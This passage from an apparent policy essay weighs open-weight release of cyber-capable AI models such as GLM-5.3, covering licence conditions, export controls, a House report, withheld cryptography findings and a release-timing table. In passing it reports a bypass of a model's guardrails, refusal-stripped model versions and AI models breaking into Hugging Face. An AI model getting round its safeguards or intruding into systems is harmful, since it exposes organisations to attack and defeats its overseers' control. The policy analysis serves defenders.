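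This licence condition is a weak safety measure. Criminals ignore licences, and smaller hosting companies can offer the same weights without a review. The condition covers the largest cloud companies, which probably have better resources than most for detecting abuse. It may still be useful if Z.ai makes those companies monitor their customers, but Z.ai alone decides what the review involves and could equally use it to bargain with large competitors. GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence, without this condition.

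An open-weight developer's most effective safeguard may be how it trains its model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws but didn't intend its ExploitBench score to more than double. During training, a developer could measure how well the model exploits flaws and, if that ability rises too far, publish an earlier version.

This needn't make the model much worse at ordinary programming, as Kimi K3's strong coding scores and weak exploit scores suggest. Others could still add the missing practice, but that takes far more skill than downloading a version with the refusals already removed.

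### Brockman's warning and the case for release

On 17 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name GLM-5.3, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that he linked to it.

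Brockman didn't ask Z.ai to keep the weights private. Most of his post advises defenders to give the security team an AI agent, check systems exposed to the internet first, work through known flaws, and apply for trusted access before an emergency. As an example, he had ChatGPT, using the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, examine his own simple website. In about 15 minutes it listed 13 problems, many of them probably not exploitable on their own, then spent an hour fixing them.

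OpenAI sells these tools and competes with Z.ai, so Brockman had reasons to give this warning. He had also just needed to explain how OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a breach that he said showed the company had underestimated them. But his advice is good even if he exaggerated the danger, because every measure he recommended also helps against attackers who use closed models.

The accuracy of the warning is hard to judge. GLM-5.3 made attacks on fully updated versions of Firefox cheaper, but by early November investigators had traced no publicly known attack to an exploit it had built. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the threat might be overstated, partly because Kimi K3 had built no full exploits in government tests. That result was weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark.

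Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools instead of depending on a few closed providers. Axios reported its claim that an open world needs "an open shield". Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to its models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who criticised the model's safeguards, also accept that it can help defenders.

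These are good reasons to give defenders access, but most of them don't require publishing the weights. Z.ai could have offered maintainers free use of the hosted model for several months before releasing the weights. The weights matter more to a defender who wants to keep sensitive data in-house, as Hugging Face did when it was broken into. They also matter to a defender whose provider may cut off access, which the US government had just shown was possible.

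A long delay would also have been expensive for Z.ai. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek called the company's commercial footing "completely unsustainable", and publishing weights is one way to win users quickly. A voluntary delay therefore requires a company to give up growth it badly needs while its competitors may release without waiting. Even so, Z.ai's delay sets a precedent that other developers could extend.

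### The export controls of June 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Until the government lifted the controls, many defenders lacked the strongest models, while attackers had a better free model than before. Axios quoted Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as saying that Chinese military hackers were likely "laughing hilariously" at Americans cutting each other off. A security researcher told Axios that such limits could leave defenders less able to anticipate what Chinese models would soon be able to do.

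The controls could still have been justified if the reported bypass of Fable's guardrails had given attackers a new capability, but Anthropic found that it hadn't. A government considering such an order should first test the models attackers can already download. Otherwise, it may use up defenders' head start to block a capability that is already public.

### Testing before open release

Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including successors to GLM-5.3. After Irregular's results in October, The Straits Times reported similar calls for more safety testing and better safeguards. Testing is most useful before the weights are released, while the developer can still decide against releasing them.

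The US can't force a Chinese developer to submit to tests or act on the results, but it can test any model the developer offers as a hosted service, as the Kimi K3 assessment showed. A norm of offering hosted access for several weeks before releasing the weights would give testing institutes time to finish their tests. It would also give defenders an early warning, even if the developer released the weights despite the results.

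China's government could require its companies to do such testing. It may instead limit foreign access to its strongest models, which Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports it is considering. If those limits also stopped companies from publishing weights, the lag would depend on developers in other countries.

### The House chairs' report

The Republican chairs of two US House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. One of their questions, which the House Committee on Homeland Security set out in July, was how to avoid making cyber defenders choose between restricted or expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

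The lawmakers' November report makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several: banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

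These measures would control which models American organisations use but would not limit which ones attackers can get. They could reduce the risk from hidden flaws in Chinese models, although *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks. A ban could also take a useful tool from a federal contractor whose closed model refuses to analyse an intrusion, unless it made an exception for isolated security work.

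A general ban on freely downloadable models would be even harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns in Outlook India's report that a ban could conflict with constitutional protection for speech. Many companies would also have to change their systems. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, showing that 60% of its American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figures exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

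Uren likes the report's proposal for an American alternative, which Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes as a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This would give defenders more choice, but it would probably also shorten the lag between frontier and open models, because open developers could train on frontier models' answers. Attackers can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one, so the initiative would need a rule for cyber abilities, such as testing models before release or leaving exploit practice out of the training.

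### Withholding a method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding the methods while organisations change their systems.

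They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Record reported that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use and that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed it as new and valid.

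Secrecy harms defenders less here than it does with a model that finds software flaws, because a maintainer needs to know about a flaw to repair it, whereas an organisation can replace old cryptography with the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with it. The missing details do make it harder to decide which systems to change first. Anthropic was willing to publish when a discovery didn't threaten systems in this way. A few days earlier, it had released an attack on some forms of lattice cryptography. A panel of cryptographers judged that the attack didn't break the US standards.

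Keeping the methods secret won't stop someone else from discovering them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and other developers now know from the announcement that there is something to find. If open-weight models lag by four to nine months here as well, one could have the necessary ability between April and September 2027. The two companies should have switched by then or soon afterwards, but many older devices will not have. Even a fast switch is too late for some data, because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have a method.

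### Matching the release to the repairs

A release decision depends mainly on when an open-weight model will match the ability and how fast defenders can repair the affected systems. By the earlier formula, a six-month window avoids about 59% of the harm with fast repairs (r = 0.15) and about 11% with slow ones (r = 0.02). The table below is a rough guide based on that difference. "Full release" means giving everyone the ability without cyber guardrails, which for an open-weight developer means publishing the weights.

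Developers estimating when an open-weight model will match a new model should count only one that is about as reliable. GLM-5.3 can build browser exploits, but Mythos 5.1 succeeds more than four times as often, so Mythos 5.1 did not yet have an open-weight match when Anthropic tested them. An open-weight developer should estimate when somebody else would publish a match, because its own release would make the capability openly available immediately.

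| Expected arrival of an open match | Fast repairs, such as browsers and cloud services | Slow repairs, such as hospital and factory equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Already available | Full release of that ability | Full release of that ability, with money for isolating or replacing old systems |
| Within about three months | Trusted access until the main fixes are installed, then general release with guardrails | General release with guardrails, plus trusted access for defenders |
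| In three to nine months | Withholding from the public, with trusted access for those who can ship fixes | Guardrails and wide trusted access, with staff and money for repairs |
| In more than nine months, or unknown | Withholding until users have installed the fixes, then guardrails | Withholding for as long as repairs are making progress |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suits browsers if open-weight models are three to nine months from matching it. It also threatened equipment that takes longer to repair, for which wider trusted access and more help with repairs would have been better. A developer can't withhold a model for one kind of software and release it for another, but it can choose trusted users who cover both. In April, Anthropic could have done this by including makers of industrial control equipment alongside the browser and cloud companies that got access first.
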